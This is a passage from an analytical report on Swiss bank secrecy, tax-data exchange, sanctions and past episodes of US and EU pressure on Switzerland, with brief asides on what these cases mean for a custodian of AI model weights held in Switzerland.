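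Switzerland did no worse than other Model 1 states. The Department of Finance points out that all of them send more account data than they receive, and in November 2024 it counted 104, including Switzerland. Switzerland also obtained a clause that entitles it to any better terms another Model 1 state gets, and it kept the exemptions for certain Swiss institutions and accounts that it had negotiated in 2013. The United States promised to keep working towards fuller reciprocity but set no date. According to the report, Switzerland accepted these terms because the United States does not take part in the international standard for exchanging account data, so there was no other way to get US account data.

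The 30 per cent tax remains a possible penalty. If the IRS notifies Switzerland that a bank is seriously failing to comply and the failure persists for 18 months, the United States can decide alone to treat the bank as a non-participant. Trouble is likely to arise when clients cannot or will not supply an American tax number, because the American computer system then rejects the entire report on that account. The Swiss negotiators could not get this requirement changed and had to rely on temporary relief and an assurance that Washington was working on a general solution.

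The new agreement is not yet in force. It needs no vote in Congress, but the Swiss parliament must approve it, and Swiss citizens can demand a referendum. When the governments signed it, the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland and United States agree on mutual exchange of financial account data* (2024) gave 2027 as the expected start. In January 2026 SIF moved the earliest start to 2028. KPMG's client alert *Switzerland* (2026) reported that SIF moved it again on 29 June 2026, to 1 January 2029. The first year under the new agreement still uses the old reporting method, so data will continue to flow only one way until the two tax offices make their first exchange, which can't happen before 2030.

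### Wegelin

FATCA covers accounts from 2014 onwards. For earlier years the United States used criminal law, and its most striking target after UBS was Wegelin, a private bank in St Gallen founded in 1741 and the oldest in Switzerland. Wegelin had accepted American clients leaving UBS. It had no branch outside Switzerland, and its partners believed this put them beyond the reach of American prosecutors as long as they obeyed Swiss law.

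They were wrong because Wegelin, like other foreign banks, needed an account at a bank in the United States to handle dollar payments. Prosecutors in New York charged Wegelin in February 2012 and seized more than 16 million dollars from its account at a UBS branch in Connecticut. The partners had sold most of the business to the Swiss bank Raiffeisen a few days earlier. In January 2013 Wegelin pleaded guilty to conspiracy, admitted helping Americans hide more than 1.2 billion dollars, and agreed to pay about 58 million dollars more. It then closed after more than 270 years.

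The Wegelin case showed other Swiss banks that having no American offices would not protect them from US prosecution, and that a criminal charge alone could end a private bank. Wegelin had broken up before any court reached a verdict, which lends some support to FINMA's claim in 2009 that a charge would have endangered UBS, although UBS was far larger and might have received more state help.

### Parliament refuses, and the government issues permits

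By 2013 more than a dozen Swiss banks were under American investigation, and many others feared they would be next. The United States was willing to let them settle if they described their American business in detail, including which employees had handled it. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code was an obstacle because it forbids anyone to perform official acts for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission, and collecting evidence for a foreign prosecutor can count as such an act. Swiss law also protected employees' data.

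In May 2013 the Federal Council asked parliament for an urgent law, soon nicknamed the "Lex USA", that would allow the banks to cooperate for one year. Members of parliament objected to voting without seeing the terms of the American offer, which Washington would not publish in advance. Some also disliked changing Swiss law at a foreign government's request, and others thought the banks should solve their own problem. The smaller chamber, the Council of States, supported the bill. In June the National Council voted roughly two to one against debating its details, and the bill failed when it refused again the next day.

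The refusal made less difference than it seemed to, because Article 271 already allowed the government to grant permission in individual cases. On 3 July 2013 the Federal Council set out a model permit that any bank could apply for. A bank with a permit could give the Americans information about its business and staff, but employees had to receive notice and could go to court. The permit did not cover clients' names, which could still leave Switzerland only through the treaty procedure.

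The government could fairly claim that it had stayed within the law, and it gave employees better protection than UBS's clients had in February 2009. But most of what parliament had declined to authorise went ahead, bank by bank. The Federal Council has the same power to authorise cooperation by any custodian on Swiss soil. Article 271 might stop a custodian from helping a foreign government on its own initiative, but it would not stop the Federal Council from permitting that help.

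### The programme for Swiss banks

The US Justice Department published its offer to Swiss banks on 29 August 2013. Banks already under criminal investigation could not join. Any other bank that suspected it had broken American tax law could describe its conduct, pay a penalty and receive a non-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would not charge it while it kept to the terms. Banks that believed they had done nothing wrong could apply for a letter confirming that they were not targets.

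The penalty depended on when a bank had taken the money. It was 20 per cent of the highest total value of the undeclared American accounts that existed on 1 August 2008, soon after the IRS served its summons on UBS. It rose to 30 per cent for accounts opened from then until the end of February 2009, and to 50 per cent for later ones. A bank with 100 million dollars in old undeclared accounts owed 20 million, but if it had accepted the same money from clients leaving UBS in the summer of 2009, it owed 50 million. A bank could reduce the penalty by showing that a client had declared the account or later confessed to the IRS.

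Banks also had to tell American authorities what had happened to accounts that American clients closed. They withheld the names, which remained formally protected, but listed the amounts and the banks that received the money. With enough of these lists, investigators could follow a client from bank to bank and then write a treaty request precise enough for the Swiss tax office to identify him.

From March 2015 to January 2016, the Justice Department signed agreements with 80 banks, which paid about 1.36 billion dollars in total, an average of 17 million each. Many were cantonal or regional banks with few American clients. Unlike UBS, these banks volunteered, to avoid a charge like Wegelin's.

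### Credit Suisse, twice

Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, could not join the programme because it was already under investigation. On 19 May 2014 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to help American clients file false tax returns and agreed to pay about 2.6 billion dollars to the Justice Department and financial regulators. Unlike Wegelin, it survived the conviction, because its regulators let it keep its licences.

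The settlement did not require Credit Suisse to hand over its clients' names. Senator Carl Levin, whose subcommittee had investigated the bank, criticised the omission. The Swiss government could regard it as a success, since the United States had accepted that names would come only through the treaty. This was an improvement on the UBS handover of February 2009. It is less clear how much it helped the clients, because the bank promised to provide the information the United States needed to make treaty requests.

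Credit Suisse kept hiding American money after its 2014 plea agreement. On 5 May 2025 one of its companies, Credit Suisse Services, pleaded guilty to helping Americans conceal more than four billion dollars in at least 475 accounts. Bankers had falsified records and processed fictitious donation paperwork, which the Justice Department said breached the 2014 agreement. A separate non-prosecution agreement covered undeclared American accounts at the bank's Singapore branch. UBS, which had taken over the failing Credit Suisse in 2023, paid about 511 million dollars in total.

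This second case is the best evidence that FATCA can be evaded. The system depends on banks to identify their clients honestly, and for years after 2014 some bankers at a large institution under close American supervision did not. But they concealed accounts by fraud; Swiss law no longer offered a lawful way to keep such accounts from the IRS permanently.

### Automatic exchange with everyone else

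FATCA served only the United States, but it became the model for a general system. Switzerland had already agreed in March 2009 to help foreign governments with ordinary tax evasion as well as fraud, but only when they asked about a specific case. On 15 July 2014 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, adopted a common standard under which tax offices send each other account data every year without being asked.

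Swiss banks began collecting the data in 2017, and the Federal Tax Administration first exchanged data with about three dozen states in autumn 2018. Each bank establishes where a client is resident for tax purposes and reports the client's name, address, tax number, balance and income. Because reporting depends on residence rather than citizenship, Italy receives data about a Swiss citizen living in Milan but not about an Italian citizen living in Lugano. Unlike FATCA, the exchange is also reciprocal, so Swiss tax offices receive the same kinds of data about Swiss residents' accounts abroad.

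The network grew quickly. By the start of 2025 parliament had approved 120 partner states, and Switzerland had exchanged data with 108 of them in 2024, according to the government report *Genehmigung der Einführung des automatischen Informationsaustauschs über Finanzkonten mit weiteren Partnerstaaten* (2025). A separate treaty covers the European Union, and the Swiss Federal Department of Finance put a revision of it out for consultation in *Änderungsprotokoll zu dem Abkommen zwischen der Schweizerischen Eidgenossenschaft und der Europäischen Union* (2025).

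Switzerland still chooses its partners. The 2025 report proposed eight more states, including Cameroon, Mongolia and Paraguay, but in November 2026 the Federal Council approved only two, Armenia and Rwanda, with exchange to begin in 2028. The Block's *Switzerland approves 57 jurisdictions for crypto data exchange from 2028* (2026) reports that the government will check a partner's confidentiality and data security before sending anything. In the same decision, the Council named 57 possible partners for a parallel exchange of cryptoasset data.

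Until the end of 2025, parliament had to approve each new partner for sharing account data. Parliament then gave that power to the Federal Council through an amendment in force since 1 January 2026. The government needed a vote in parliament to release the UBS files in 2010, but it can now decide on its own to share the account data of a whole country's residents with that country's tax office. The consultation on the eight new states suggests little opposition. Of 33 responses, only the one from the right-wing Swiss People's Party was against.

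### The secrecy that remains

Article 47 of the Banking Act is still in force, so a spouse, business rival or neighbour has no more access to an account than before. Residents of states outside the exchange network also keep much of the old protection, although their governments may be able to request information in particular cases.

Swiss residents are the largest group whose bank accounts remain secret from the tax authorities. Swiss banks do not report residents' domestic accounts to the Swiss tax authorities, which normally rely on taxpayers' own returns. The authorities can obtain bank records in criminal proceedings for tax fraud or in special federal investigations into serious tax offences, but not for a routine check. The French tax office automatically receives information about a Lyon resident's account in Geneva, while the Geneva tax office receives none from the bank about a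 Geneva resident's account.

To encourage residents to declare their income, Switzerland also deducts 35 per cent from the dividends and most of the interest that Swiss companies and banks pay. It refunds the money to residents who declare the income, so an evader with ordinary savings often loses more than the tax would have been.

Swiss residents have defended this arrangement with political tools that foreign clients never had. When the finance ministry planned in 2013 to give cantonal tax offices easier access to bank data, opponents collected signatures for a popular initiative to write financial privacy into the constitution. The government dropped its plan, and the campaigners withdrew their initiative in January 2018. That same year, Switzerland automatically sent foreign clients' data abroad for the first time.

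## Why did Switzerland give way on bank secrecy?

Switzerland gave up bank secrecy for foreign clients but kept it for residents, which suggests that a change of mind about helping tax evaders was not the main cause. Three other causes may explain more: American control of dollar payments, joint pressure from the OECD and the G20 (a group of large economies) in 2009, and the big banks' wish to settle. All three played some part, but each fits different dates and concessions.

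### How an indictment can break a bank

A Swiss bank can't easily move dollars without American help. Suppose a trader in Geneva pays a Brazilian exporter for coffee in dollars. The trader's bank instructs a bank in New York, where it holds a dollar account, to pass the money to the account of the exporter's bank. This process, called dollar clearing, gives American authorities power over the payment even though the buyer, the seller and their banks are all elsewhere.

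Patrick Emmenegger (2015) argued in *The long arm of justice* that this dependence lets American authorities force foreign banks into punitive settlements, because an accused bank may not survive long enough to defend itself in court. In a blog post based on the article, he explained that other banks generally stop dealing with a bank once it is indicted in the United States. Each has a reason to leave before the others do, and the accused bank soon runs out of cash. Prosecutors can therefore force a settlement just by convincing a bank that they are considering a charge.

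This account fits the events of 2008 and 2009 well. *Indirect Compellence and Institutional Change* (Überbacher and Scherer, 2020) describes how most Swiss politicians had for years rejected demands on bank secrecy from Germany, France, Italy, Britain and the OECD. The Swiss authorities then handed over UBS files ten weeks after American prosecutors first threatened to indict the bank. Emmenegger's account also suggests that Credit Suisse survived a guilty plea in 2014, when Wegelin had not survived a charge, because American authorities had learned to keep other banks informed about a case to prevent panic.

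Dollar clearing cannot explain the timing by itself, because Swiss banks had depended on it for decades. According to *Regulatory Territory and General Deterrence Across Borders*, a paper on how Swiss banks responded to American enforcement, the Justice Department and the IRS did not use the US conspiracy law against foreign banks in tax cases until 2008. By then Birkenfeld had given prosecutors a case, and the financial crisis had left UBS too weak to fight it. Emmenegger (2017), in *Swiss banking secrecy and the problem of international cooperation in tax matters*, also stresses that the Americans took advantage of a scandal during the crisis.

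*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains more generally why some states can do this and others cannot. A state needs legal power over the hubs of a network and domestic institutions able to use that power. The United States had both for the dollar network. But it could not read the names of UBS's clients, because Swiss banks stored client data on servers in Switzerland to keep it from foreign authorities. Prosecutors therefore threatened UBS's access to the dollar network to make the Swiss release the names. A custodian that kept model weights in a Swiss vault would rely on much the same defence, which failed in 2009 because UBS could not move its dollar business to Switzerland along with its servers.

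### Banks as hostages

UBS could not lawfully hand over the names without the Swiss state, so the United States had to get the state to act as well. Überbacher and Scherer call this "indirect compellence" and compare it to hostage-taking. The American authorities threatened the banks, and Swiss policy makers could end the threat by weakening bank secrecy.

Threatening a bank puts pressure on a government only if the government needs the bank. In 2009 Swiss banks employed 135,900 people and produced about seven per cent of the country's economic output. UBS and Credit Suisse each had total commitments, on and off their balance sheets, of more than 150 per cent of Switzerland's annual output. According to Emmenegger, the banks depended on the American market and Switzerland depended on its largest banks. Wegelin was too small for its failure to endanger the economy, and no Swiss authority issued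 an emergency order to save it.

Swiss politicians also disagreed about how much protecting the banks was worth. The business-friendly parties, which held about 38 per cent of the seats in the National Council after the 2011 election, had defended secrecy partly because it was good for the banks. Once secrecy endangered the banks, concern for them became a reason to give it up. The nationalist Swiss People's Party, with about 27 per cent, saw secrecy as a symbol of sovereignty. The Socialists and Greens, together also with about 27 per cent, already opposed it. Concessions could therefore win a majority, but not reliably, as the defeat of the "Lex USA" in 2013 showed.

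### The OECD and the G20 in March 2009

Switzerland was under pressure from other governments as well as the United States. *The U.S. Tax Program for Swiss banks*, a paper on the programme's penalties, notes that the OECD had led several initiatives for more tax transparency before the American cases began. Switzerland resisted them until 13 March 2009, when the Federal Council agreed to help other countries investigate ordinary tax evasion.

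The G20's leaders were due to meet in London on 2 April, and governments were discussing a blacklist of uncooperative tax havens. Liechtenstein and Andorra made similar promises the day before Switzerland, and Austria and Luxembourg did so on the same day. None of the four had a large bank facing an American indictment, so the threat of a blacklist is the better explanation for the March concession. The threat also left Switzerland without its main allies in resisting, Austria and Luxembourg.

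Joint pressure cannot explain the handover of UBS files, which happened more than three weeks earlier. Joint pressure also achieved much less. A foreign tax office still had to know roughly whom it was looking for, and Switzerland had to renegotiate its tax treaties one at a time. On the day of the London summit, the OECD put Switzerland on a list of countries that had promised to meet its standard but had not yet met it. Switzerland left the list that September after signing its twelfth agreement, so for some months it could satisfy the OECD by signing treaties while revealing very few names.

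The wider change came in 2014, when Switzerland accepted automatic exchange of account data after the United States had shown with FATCA that banks worldwide could be made to report. The American and multilateral causes are hard to separate by this point, because European governments wanted the data that Washington was already getting, and Switzerland could no longer easily argue that its banks were unable to supply it.

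### The banks' interest in settling

Bank secrecy was profitable, so Swiss banks defended it strongly. They managed 26 per cent of the world's cross-border private wealth in 2009, according to figures from their own association cited by Überbacher and Scherer. A Swiss newspaper estimated that Swiss accounts held 800 billion francs of undeclared money in 2008.

Once US prosecutors threatened to indict UBS, its American clients became a danger to the bank, which could protect itself by handing over their names. UBS kept its access to dollars, while the clients faced prosecution and back taxes. Anyone who deposits AI models with a custodian should worry about the same conflict of interest.

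UBS wanted to settle because prosecutors threatened it. Its wish to settle helps explain why the pressure reached Bern so quickly, but not where the pressure came from. Banks also did not always get what they wanted from the state. The Lex USA would have helped many of them, but it failed.

### The weak case for protecting tax evaders

Few foreign governments would defend a country that sheltered other countries' tax evaders, but that was as true in 1990 as in 2009, so it cannot explain why Switzerland gave way when it did. The moral argument had not won over Swiss voters either. They rejected a Socialist proposal against bank secrecy in 1984, and residents still have it, which shows that many Swiss continue to accept the principle.

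Switzerland's weak case mattered mostly because it left the country without support from other states. When the United States sued for information on 52,000 accounts, the Swiss argued that an American court should not override Swiss law, which meant they did not have to defend tax evasion. That argument worked better, and the United States settled for a much smaller request. An AI custodian would start from a stronger position if it were protecting states that had done nothing wrong, since some of them might protest on its behalf. Their protests would make Switzerland harder to coerce, but would not reduce American control over dollars.

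### The Washington Accord and six years of delay

American financial pressure on Switzerland is much older than the UBS case. In June 1941, six months before it entered the Second World War, the United States froze the assets of several European countries, including Switzerland. The Swiss then needed a licence to use their money in the United States. The Allies also blacklisted Swiss firms that traded with Germany and its partners.

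Switzerland was isolated by the end of the war. Legal Anthology's *Das Washingtoner Abkommen von 1946* describes how Allied pressure led the country to block German assets, cut exports to Germany to a minimum and end almost all transit traffic to Italy. The Allies now wanted the German property in Switzerland for reparations, along with gold that Germany had looted and sold to the Swiss. They invited a Swiss delegation to Washington in February 1946.

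*U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*, a US government history, notes that the Swiss had already rejected the occupying powers' legal claim to German assets abroad. Dean Acheson, who had led the State Department's economic blockade of the neutral countries, later wrote that if the Swedes were stubborn, the Swiss were "the cube of stubbornness".

The two sides nevertheless reached an agreement in May. Switzerland would pay 250 million francs, about 58 million dollars, to settle the gold claims. It would also sell the German property and split the proceeds equally with the Allies. In return, the United States would unblock Swiss assets and the Allies would end the blacklists. Parliament approved the accord by 142 votes to 29 in one chamber and 24 to 11 in the other, according to a talk published by the Swiss Embassy in London.

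Historians disagree about who did better on the gold. FCIT's *Postwar Allied-Swiss Negotiations* says American officials first asked for 200 million dollars, more than three times what they got. But Dodis' *The Washington Agreement of 1946*, from the research centre that publishes Switzerland's diplomatic documents, says the sum was only slightly below Allied demands that the Swiss had considered impossible to meet. The two accounts may be comparing the result with different stages of the talks. Either way, Switzerland paid "without recognition of a legal obligation", so it did not have to concede the principle.

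Switzerland gained much more from the part of the accord that took time to carry out. German owners were to receive compensation in German money, and the Swiss would not start selling the owners' property until everyone had agreed on an exchange rate between the franc and the Reichsmark. When Allied diplomats met in Bern in July 1946 to prepare a common reply to the Swiss note, the French representative sided with the Swiss, and the Allies could not answer for more than a year. American diplomats heard from a Swiss source that France badly needed a Swiss loan and wanted to buy some of the German assets. This was hearsay, but it would explain the French position.

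A new agreement replaced this part of the accord in 1952. Switzerland was to pay the three Allied governments 121.5 million francs (about 28 million dollars), and West Germany was to supply the money under a separate agreement with the Swiss (FCDO, 1953, the British foreign ministry's treaty series). American officials had estimated the German property at between 250 and 750 million dollars, so the Allies' half would have come to at least 125 million. Even if the lowest estimate was too high, the Allies received far less than they had expected.

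The delay worked because the Allies had given up their best means of pressure in 1946. They also disagreed among themselves, and by 1952 the Western powers wanted West Germany as a partner. Above all, they could not carry out the demand themselves, because only Swiss officials could find and sell property in Switzerland.

### The boycott threat of 1998

The 1946 talks did not settle what would happen to the dormant accounts of the many Jews who had put money in Swiss banks before the war and were then murdered. The negotiators discussed heirless assets, but the accord did not mention them, and Dodis notes that a letter on the subject stayed confidential. Jewish organisations raised the question again in the mid-1990s, and Swissinfo's *When Swiss banks settled with Holocaust survivors* (2018) calls the resulting dispute Switzerland's biggest foreign policy crisis since the Second World War.

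Much of the pressure came from American states and cities, which had large sums of public money to place with banks. Officials in California and New York imposed sanctions in 1997 and suspended them early the next year to help the talks. Alan Hevesi, New York City's chief financial officer, led a committee representing about 800 state and local officials. California's treasurer alone invested $1 billion to $2 billion a day in short-term deposits, and his state had at times held as much as $2.2 billion with the three big Swiss banks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nazi-Era Claims Spark Sanctions on Swiss Banks*.

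The US federal government opposed these boycotts. In March 1998 it joined the Swiss government in calling them "unjustified and counterproductive", according to a chronology by the Swiss Parliament. That summer the banks made a "final" offer of 600 million dollars, against a demand for 1.5 billion, and the talks broke down. Despite the federal opposition, Hevesi's committee then announced sanctions that would tighten in stages. The Swiss government called them illegal and the banks threatened to sue, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency.

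On 12 August, less than three weeks before sanctions by some 20 states and 30 cities were due to begin, the banks settled for 1.25 billion dollars. They had doubled their final offer within about six weeks. The officials withdrew their threat the next day, and Hevesi's spokeswoman told CNN that the sanctions had been meant to push the banks into a deal. The boycott does not account for the whole sum, since the banks also faced class action suits in American courts and enormous public anger. The claims were also much stronger than Switzerland's case for hiding tax evaders' accounts.

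The Swiss government was not a party to the settlement. It had refused to join the talks and objected to the sanctions, but the banks could pay without its permission. A host government can refuse and still lose if a private custodian can settle on its own. In the 52,000-account case in 2009, however, the Swiss government prepared to seize UBS's documents to stop the bank from settling this way.

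### The tariffs of 2025

In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39 per cent tariff on imports from Switzerland, one of the highest rates for any country, to reduce the American trade deficit. This time it had not asked for client data. About 18 per cent of Switzerland's goods exports went to the United States, and the Swiss government estimated that the tariffs affected around 60 per cent of those, or roughly a tenth of all goods exports. The tariffs hit watchmakers and machine builders hard, but medicines were exempt.

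Switzerland gave way in just over three months. The heads of six large Swiss firms, including Rolex and Richemont, visited President Trump in early November, and on 14 November the two governments agreed to a 15 per cent tariff. According to TRT World's *US cuts Swiss tariffs to 15% after Switzerland pledges $200B investment*, Swiss companies said they intended to invest 200 billion dollars in the United States by the end of 2028. Switzerland also lowered tariffs on American fish and some farm goods, and set annual duty-free quotas of 500 tonnes for beef, 1,000 for bison and 1,500 for poultry.

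The Swiss government's *Declaration of intent between the USA and Switzerland on US additional tariffs* (2025) describes the deal as non-binding. The deal's value became doubtful in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down most of the tariffs and the United States introduced a temporary 10 per cent rate. Switzerland might have done better by waiting, but its exporters faced 39 per cent tariffs at the time and the government could not count on the ruling. The economy ministry kept negotiating for a binding agreement, according to Newsmax's *Switzerland Still Aiming for Legally Binding Trade Deal With US* (2026).

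A new 12.5 per cent tariff followed in July, this time over alleged failures to keep goods made with forced labour out of supply chains. The European Union paid only 10 per cent, according to Swissinfo's *US imposes new tariff of 12.5% on Switzerland over forced labour*, so Switzerland's earlier concessions had not secured it equal treatment. In November 2026 the US trade representative proposed up to 15 per cent for both Switzerland and the EU, citing industrial overcapacity. Le News' *America to raise tariffs on Swiss imports to 15%* (2026) reports that Bern rejected the accusations but assumes the proposal respects the 2025 ceiling. Trump will set the final rate after hearings due on 25 January.

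### MBaer Merchant Bank in 2026

In 2026, the United States also threatened the access to dollars of MBaer Merchant Bank, a small Zurich bank. FINMA had already found "serious, systematic shortcomings" in the bank's defences against money laundering, according to Debevoise's *FinCEN Proposes Cutting Off Swiss Bank MBaer’s U.S. Financial System Access* (2026), and had ordered the withdrawal of its licence. MBaer had appealed.

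On 26 February the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) declared MBaer a "primary money laundering concern", citing support for illicit actors linked to Russia, Iran and Venezuela. The proposed rule would forbid American banks to hold accounts for MBaer. To prevent MBaer from getting around the ban, it would also require them to take reasonable steps to avoid processing MBaer's payments through other foreign banks' American accounts. FinCEN relied on Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which does not require a criminal charge.

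The next day MBaer withdrew its appeal in response to the threat, according to the American law firm Willkie (2026), and FINMA's liquidation order stood. The rule was still only a proposal, and another law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, thought it unlikely to have much practical effect because the bank was already being wound up.

This case is weak evidence of whether Switzerland would resist, since its own regulator wanted the bank closed. But MBaer had a right to be heard by a Swiss court, and the American proposal made that right useless to it within a day. A custodian that needed dollars to pay for chips or electricity could end up in the same position.

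### When Switzerland yields fast and when delay pays

Two differences between the cases seem to matter most. The American side could sometimes do the damage by its own decision, and at other times needed a court or its allies. Some demands could be met with a single payment or transfer, while others took Swiss officials years of work.

| Case | Could the Americans act alone? | What the demand required | Result |
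|---|---|---|---|
| German property, 1946–1952 | No, once they had agreed to end the freeze | Years of work by Swiss officials | 28 million dollars, against the 125 million or more expected |
| Dormant accounts, 1998 | Yes | One settlement | 1.25 billion dollars of the 1.5 billion demanded, in about six weeks |
| UBS files, February 2009 | Yes | One transfer | Data on 255 clients, in ten weeks |
| UBS accounts, August 2009 | No, they needed a court order | A decision on each file | About 4,450 accounts of 52,000, after six months |
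| Tariffs, 2025 | Yes, until the Supreme Court ruled | A package of trade concessions | A deal in just over three months |

Switzerland or its banks yielded quickly when the United States could act alone and large Swiss firms stood to lose heavily. The people with most to lose from the concession, the banks' shareholders in 1998 and the clients in February 2009, also took no part in the negotiations. Delay won better terms in 1946–1952 and in the suit for 52,000 accounts, when the demand depended on Swiss cooperation and the other side had to wait for somebody else. Delay over FATCA also gave clients who refused consent more time.

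A few cases cannot prove a rule, and these differed in many ways, including how legitimate the demands were. Still, the tariffs show that the United States does not need to threaten the body that holds the asset. It could pressure Swiss watchmakers or banks to obtain something from a custodian that does no business in dollars. A demand for a copy of model weights would resemble the February 2009 demand for the UBS files much more than the demand to sell German property, because Swiss officials could comply in an evening.

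## Why did Switzerland adopt the EU sanctions on Russia, and what happened to the assets?

In February 2022 the European Union wanted Switzerland to block assets that its banks held for Russians, a demand for denial rather than the disclosure the United States had sought in the tax cases. Russia invaded Ukraine on Thursday 24 February. The Swiss government declined that day and the next to freeze the assets of people on the EU's sanctions list, but froze them the following Monday.

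### From anti-evasion rules to a freeze

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Switzerland did not adopt the EU's sanctions and only tried to stop people from using Swiss territory to get around them. This was still its policy on 23 February 2022, when the Federal Council repeated that aim and promised to examine the new EU sanctions after Russia had recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine as states, according to *Eastern Ukraine* (2022) by the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), which administers Swiss sanctions.

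A Russian on the EU list with 20 million francs in a Geneva bank could still spend the money under the anti-evasion rules of that week, although his bank had to report him to SECO and no other Swiss bank could take him on as a new client. The sanctions bar him from using the money.

On the day of the invasion Ignazio Cassis, the foreign minister and that year's president, said that "neutrality does not mean indifference". But he also said that the EU's measures would enter Swiss law only "in the form of anti-circumvention measures" (Revill and Koltrowitz, Reuters). Livia Leu, the state secretary at the foreign ministry, defended the decision by pointing to Switzerland's good offices, the help it gives to governments that are not talking to each other. She alluded to its role as protecting power between Russia and Georgia.

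The new rules took effect at six o'clock on Friday evening. They barred banks from new business with 363 more people and four organisations, according to SECO's *Situation in Ukraine* (2022). Cassis and the economics minister, Guy Parmelin, still refused to go further that day. Cassis argued that Switzerland would lose its diplomatic credibility if it followed EU sanctions automatically, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland faces pressure to toughen sanctions on Russia* (2022).

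On 28 February the Federal Council reversed its position, adopted the EU packages of 23 and 25 February and immediately froze the assets of everyone listed, including President Putin, his prime minister and his foreign minister, according to SECO's *Switzerland adopts EU sanctions against Russia* (2022). It also closed Swiss airspace to Russian flights and barred five oligarchs from entering the country. On 4 March it revised the whole ordinance, banned transactions with the Russian central bank and adopted the EU's measures on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

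### Why the refusal lasted four days

The Federal Council called Russia's "unprecedented military attack on a sovereign European country" the deciding factor. This explains why Switzerland acted differently in 2022 than in 2014. It is less convincing as an explanation of why the government adopted the sanctions on Monday and not the previous Friday, when Russian troops were already close to Kyiv. Cassis said that the government first had to examine how sanctions might affect Switzerland. He also denied that the EU had pressured Switzerland, according to The Local's *Switzerland to impose sanctions on Russia* (2022).

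That denial is hard to believe. On Friday the EU's foreign affairs spokesman, Peter Stano, had publicly said that the EU expected Switzerland, "our partner, our neighbour, our ally", to follow suit. Relations with Brussels were already at a low point because talks on a framework agreement had ended the year before. Four years later Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative* described the decision as one taken "under international pressure". American pressure is harder to trace. Swissinfo's reporting at the time mentions only a general American call for the West to coordinate its sanctions.

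Swiss opinion was moving the same way. The Social Democrats handed in a petition with 20,000 signatures for full financial sanctions. Swissinfo's *Ukraine* reported that up to 20,000 people marched in Bern on Saturday and jeered the government. The radio report *Support for stronger Swiss sanctions against Russia* cited a survey in Sunday's Blick newspaper, which found 52 per cent for adopting the EU sanctions in full and 25 per cent against. In the same survey, 66 per cent wanted Switzerland to be an active mediator, so at least 18 per cent wanted both.

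Business interests weighed against adopting the sanctions, but not strongly enough to prevent it. According to the Russian embassy in Bern, about 80 per cent of Russia's commodity trade went through Switzerland, much of it handled by firms in Geneva. The finance minister, Ueli Maurer, played down the links between the Swiss and Russian financial centres as "very small". Freezing the assets would cost some banks and traders money, but neither adopting nor rejecting the sanctions threatened the survival of a bank the size of UBS.

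Switzerland gave way within days even though the EU depended on Swiss officials, since only Swiss authorities could order a Zurich bank to block an account. Such dependence is therefore not always enough to make delay work. Switzerland seems to have lacked a domestic reason to hold out. In the dispute over 52,000 UBS accounts, the government was defending Swiss law against an American court, whereas in 2022 about half the Swiss public already wanted what the EU wanted. A state that had made itself as unpopular as Russia could expect little help from delay.

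Switzerland's diplomatic role between the United States and Iran helped keep it out of some EU sanctions in 2011. Leu made a similar argument about Russia and Georgia in 2022, but the government dropped it by Monday. A diplomatic role may therefore protect a depositor only while the government faces modest political pressure to abandon it.

### The Embargo Act

The Federal Council could act in a single day because it already had the power to do so under the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Implementation of International Sanctions* (2002), usually called the Embargo Act. The Act lets Switzerland enforce sanctions ordered by the United Nations, the Organisation for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), or Switzerland's "most significant trading partners". The sanctions must also aim to secure compliance with international law, in particular respect for human rights. The Federal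 Council enacts them as ordinances without a vote in parliament, and the economics ministry can then add annexes.

The Swiss government could freeze Russian assets without anyone's approval, whereas in 2010, after a court blocked the release of the UBS files, it had to wait months for parliament's approval.

The Act does not let Switzerland create its own sanctions. Bollinger, a SECO official, told reporters in December 2022 that this was one reason for following the EU, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland has frozen CHF7.5bn in assets under Russia sanctions*. The Federal Council can get around this limit by using its constitutional power to safeguard the country's interests, which the Act leaves intact. The Ukraine ordinance cites both the Act and this power.

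The risk to a custodian of AI models depends heavily on which states count as significant trading partners, and the Act does not name any. The EU plainly qualifies, and it would be difficult to leave out the United States. The measures can restrict "scientific, technological and cultural exchange" as well as payments and goods, so they could block access to a model. The condition about international law offers some protection, because a great power that cut off a state for commercial advantage would struggle to meet it. It would have an easier case if it accused the state of aggression or serious abuses.

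### What a freeze does

The Swiss Federal Council's *Ordinance on measures related to the situation in Ukraine* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of property. Money, shares and similar holdings are "assets", and freezing them means preventing any action that would let someone manage or use them, apart from a bank's routine administration. Everything else of value, "tangible or intangible", is an "economic resource", and freezing it means preventing its use to obtain money, goods or services. Under this definition, a Russian on the sanctions list may keep a villa on Lake Geneva but may not sell it, rent it out or mortgage it. Ownership does not change, so press reports that call the Russian assets "confiscated" are wrong.

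The freeze covers the property of people and companies listed in Annex 8, of anyone acting on their behalf, and of companies they own or control, directly or indirectly. No one in Switzerland may provide them with money or economic resources, with exceptions for humanitarian work.

A bank has to apply the freeze itself, without waiting for an order, and report to SECO. It may have to judge whether a listed man still controls a company he has passed to his brother. The Federal Administrative Court ruled on 15 October 2025 that a certain degree of plausibility is enough for such a report, according to Chambers and Partners' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), a legal guide. When SECO reviews whether the freeze is lawful, it must find that the facts are more likely than not true. The lower standard for banks makes sense, because an owner could empty an account while the bank looked for proof. It also means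 someone with no link to a listed person can lose the use of an account on a bank's suspicion until SECO has looked at the case.

SECO can require anyone affected by the sanctions to supply information. Its inspectors may enter business premises unannounced during working hours, call on the police and seize incriminating material. A person who deliberately breaks the ordinance risks up to a year in prison, or five years in serious cases, and a negligent breach can bring a fine of 100,000 francs.

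Owners can contest SECO's rulings in the Federal Administrative Court under the ordinary rules of federal justice. But the freeze follows directly from the ordinance, so property presumably stays blocked during an appeal. Some owners do get their property back. The number of frozen properties fell from 17 at the end of 2023 to 14 in April 2025 because of removals from the sanctions list and cases with no legal basis for a continued freeze, according to a German news agency report carried in Bulgarian by 24 Chasa's *Швейцария увеличи замразените руски активи в страната до 8,4 млрд. долара*.

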